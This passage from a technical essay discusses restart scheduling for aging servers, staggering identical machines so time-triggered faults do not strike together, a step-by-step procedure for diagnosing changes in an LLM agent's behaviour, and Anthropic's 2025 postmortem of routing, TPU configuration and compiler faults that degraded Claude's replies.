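Restarting too early costs at most 6 per cent more than the best choice, while never restarting costs seven times as much. An operator with similar costs who is unsure of the best interval should therefore choose a short one. If each failure costs only $300, however, the best wait rises to about 360 hours, and never restarting costs less than restarting at once.

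If the risk of failure stays constant after degradation begins, the best choice is always either to restart immediately or never to restart. Each extra hour of waiting brings the same saving and the same risk as the hour before, so there is no reason to stop waiting at any particular point.

The model is hard to apply because the operator has to notice when degradation begins and know how the risk of failure grows afterwards. Dohi and colleagues also give a method that works directly from observed failure times, but in their simulation the recommended interval kept fluctuating until about 50 failures had occurred. A company with hundreds of servers might collect that many, but the retailer would have to guess the interval.

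A counter with a known limit is easier, because the risk is zero until the limit and certain when the counter reaches it. If the limit is $L$ days and the operator wants to be able to miss $m$ restarts in a row, the interval $T$ must satisfy

$$(m+1)\,T < L$$

The B200's limit is about 66.5 days, so an operator who wants room for two missed resets must schedule one at least every 22 days. Memory leaks alone would rarely justify resetting that often, since the fastest leak in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* was only about 110 MB a month.

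The best restart interval also depends on what the operator wants to protect. *Software Rejuvenation*, by Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, describes a model of a server that slows down as it ages and loses any waiting requests when it stops. The interval that minimised lost requests was much shorter than the one that maximised the server's availability. Waiting for the queue to empty before each restart reduced the losses further.

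### Whether restarts hide the fault

The usual objection to planned restarts is that they leave the fault in place and, like weekly releases, hide it. After a few years, people may forget why the schedule exists and suspend it. A working schedule also makes the repair less urgent, as the years of power-offs on the Boeing 787 suggest.

Dohi and colleagues accept that the fault remains, but point out that an operator often cannot fix it, for example because the source code is unavailable. No B200 customer could have repaired the chip's firmware. Until a supplier delivers a fix, the operator can only choose between a planned stop and an unplanned one. *Crash-Only Software* recommends designing internet services to stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Every start then exercises the recovery code, which other systems may run only in an emergency. But this design is for services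 that handle many short tasks, and an agent that crashes halfway through a refund may pay it again after restarting.

On balance, a restart schedule is sensible as long as the operator treats it as a temporary repair and records which limit it protects against and which software version will make it unnecessary. Exempting one server from the schedule keeps the fault visible. Before any unplanned restart, an engineer should copy the affected server's logs and memory. Otherwise, as with the B200, it may be weeks before anyone can examine the fault again.

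### Keeping identical servers from failing together

Trivedi and Vaidyanathan calculate the effect of restarting a cluster's servers one after another. Each server stays healthy for 240 hours on average and fails 720 hours later if nobody restarts it. With one spare server, restarting every 100 hours is best and reduces downtime by 26 per cent. With two spares, regular restarts remove at least 95 per cent of the downtime.

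These figures assume that the servers fail independently. The model has a setting for failures that hit every server at once, but the calculation did not use it. A time-triggered fault in identical servers causes that kind of failure, so an operator has to make the servers differ in some way that affects the trigger.

The easiest way to make servers differ is to stagger their uptime. Suppose the retailer has six servers and restarts each one every 30 days, with restarts five days apart. A fault that takes effect after 20 days of uptime then stops one server every five days instead of all six in one night. The other five must carry the full load, so normal traffic should use no more than five-sixths of each server's capacity. Without that margin, the first failure can overload the rest, as happened at Microsoft 365.

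Staggering limits the damage, and a server that has been running longer than the others can also show a fault early. Its lead has to be longer than the time needed to notice the fault, find a remedy and install it. If the other servers restart every 30 days, a leading server that has run for 60 days has already passed every uptime they can reach, even if one of them misses a restart. A firmware update restarts the leading server too, and its earlier record applies only to the old version. The operator can build up a new lead by delaying the update on the other servers, but an urgent security fix can't wait that long.

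For calendar faults, the spare copy with its clock set 30 days ahead gives the same kind of warning, provided it cannot send real refunds or emails. It will raise some false alarms. If the retailer renews its certificates 20 days before they expire, a copy running 30 days ahead will reject them for ten days before each renewal. The engineers can issue longer-lasting certificates to the copy, but then it no longer tests whether renewal works.

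Running two versions of a driver or server program protects some machines from a fault that is new in one version, but not from an old fault in code that both versions share. Separately written programs share less code, but they are expensive, as Trivedi and Vaidyanathan note, and they can still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's did. Each extra version also adds to the testing.

The last protection is a fallback that shares neither the code nor the clock of the main system. For the retailer, this could be a web form that collects refund requests for staff to decide by hand. If the form showed staff the same order dates without years, it would share part of the January fault. Staff also need to practise using the form, because it will receive all the refund requests on the day it is needed.

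### Why copies of one model don't protect each other

A company can run three copies of a model and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy makes a random mistake on one request in 1,000, and all mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2 = 0.000003$$

or about once in 330,000 requests. Voting works well here because the copies draw their tokens independently.

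Now suppose the model always gives the wrong answer to one particular kind of request, which makes up one request in 1,000. All three copies have the same weights, so they make the same mistake and the vote is still wrong once in 1,000 requests, however many more copies are added. If a date triggers the mistake, all the copies start making it on the same day.

A model from another developer is a better check because it may behave differently. But both models may have learned from much of the same text, and an order date without a year can mislead both.

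### Finding the cause of an unexplained change

Restarts and fallbacks buy time to find the cause. In the formula $y_t = F(\theta, x_t, m_t, e_t)$, a change in behaviour can come from the weights, the input, the stored data or the condition of the serving software. Each test changes one of these and leaves the others alone, preferably on a copy of the system:

1. Save the logs, the memory file and the state of an affected server.
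2. List everything that changed in the weeks before the first bad reply, including settings and traffic routing.
3. Replay complete inputs from before the change, with the dates and notes they contained at the time.
4. Take a request that now fails and run it with an old copy of the memory file.
5. Run the same request with the date set back, first only in the prompt and then on the system clock.
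6. Restart one affected server and compare it with one that is still running.
7. Run the request on a different kind of chip.

The restart comes late because it can erase the fault being investigated.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Old inputs now get worse replies | The weights, serving software or hardware |
| Old inputs still get good replies | Something newer: the requests, notes, date or outside world |
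| An old memory file removes the fault | The agent's notes |
| An earlier date in the prompt removes it | The model's handling of the date |
| Only an earlier system clock removes it | A program around the model, or an expired item |
| The restarted server recovers and the other doesn't | Accumulated state or an uptime counter |
| The fault occurs on only one kind of chip | The chip, its driver or its compiler |
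| Undoing a recent change removes it | That change, or an older fault that it exposed |
| Nothing removes it | A change in the world, or a trigger the tests don't reproduce |

In the retailer's January case, requests from October still get good replies when resent, which suggests that the model and the servers are not the cause. The kettle refund fails with any copy of the memory file and on a freshly restarted server. Changing the prompt's date from 3 January to 30 December makes it succeed, so the engineers know to look at the dates in the input.

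Some results are easy to misread. A restart also loads new certificates and settings, so recovery doesn't prove there was a memory leak. A program with its clock set back may reject a certificate as not yet valid. If the agent's notes turn out to be the cause, the substitutions used in AgingBench can show whether it failed when writing, finding or using them.

Testing for an intermittent fault also takes many repeats. A tester needs about 373 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The procedure is also much less reliable when several faults are active at once, because removing one may make little visible difference.

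### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic had this difficulty in August and September 2025, when three faults made Claude's replies worse. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's postmortem gives these details:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix from 4 September |
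| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | Undone on 2 September |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | Likely next tokens sometimes dropped | Undone from 4 September |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get a series of poor replies while another saw nothing wrong. A tester who sent 373 messages in a single conversation might have reached only one server.

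The compiler fault had a longer history. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could convert some of the operations to a more precise 32-bit format. Probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4010, for example, round to the same number in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit format, so two operations could rank the same tokens differently. These mismatches sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024, for requests at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround.

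In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch in precision. They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens. This operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic confirmed that the second fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Sonnet 4 may have had all three faults at once in late August, so correcting the wrong setting on 2 September would have removed only some of its problems.

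Anthropic's pre-release tests included benchmarks, spot checks and a trial on a small group of servers. They missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a reply with one bad token could still pass. The results were also noisy, and engineers had no clear way to connect the growing complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect that day's routing change.

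Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because complaints persisted and were increasing. The compiler fault was especially hard to isolate because it changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a small program that they could send to the compiler's developers. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs), which suggested that the fault was in the TPU version of the operation.

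Using different chips had contained two of the faults, since neither affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services. It also made diagnosis harder, because customers on different platforms reported different symptoms. Anthropic wrote in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it saw no ongoing issues, but according to the postmortem, a tiny share of requests on Google's cloud still went to the wrong servers until 16 September.

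Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed. It also developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems, where they could catch routing errors.

Changes that Anthropic made, rather than time, triggered these faults. Its account does not attribute any of them to a date, an uptime or a full counter. The compiler fault was dormant, in the sense used here, until Anthropic removed the workaround. Restarting a server would presumably have loaded the same faulty code again.

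The idle-session bug in Claude Code in 2026 was different, because a change introduced it but an hour without activity triggered it. Anthropic says the bug then lasted for the rest of that process. Restarting the program would therefore probably have cleared it until the next idle hour. The company could immediately rule out the servers that run the model, but an unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the versions customers used.
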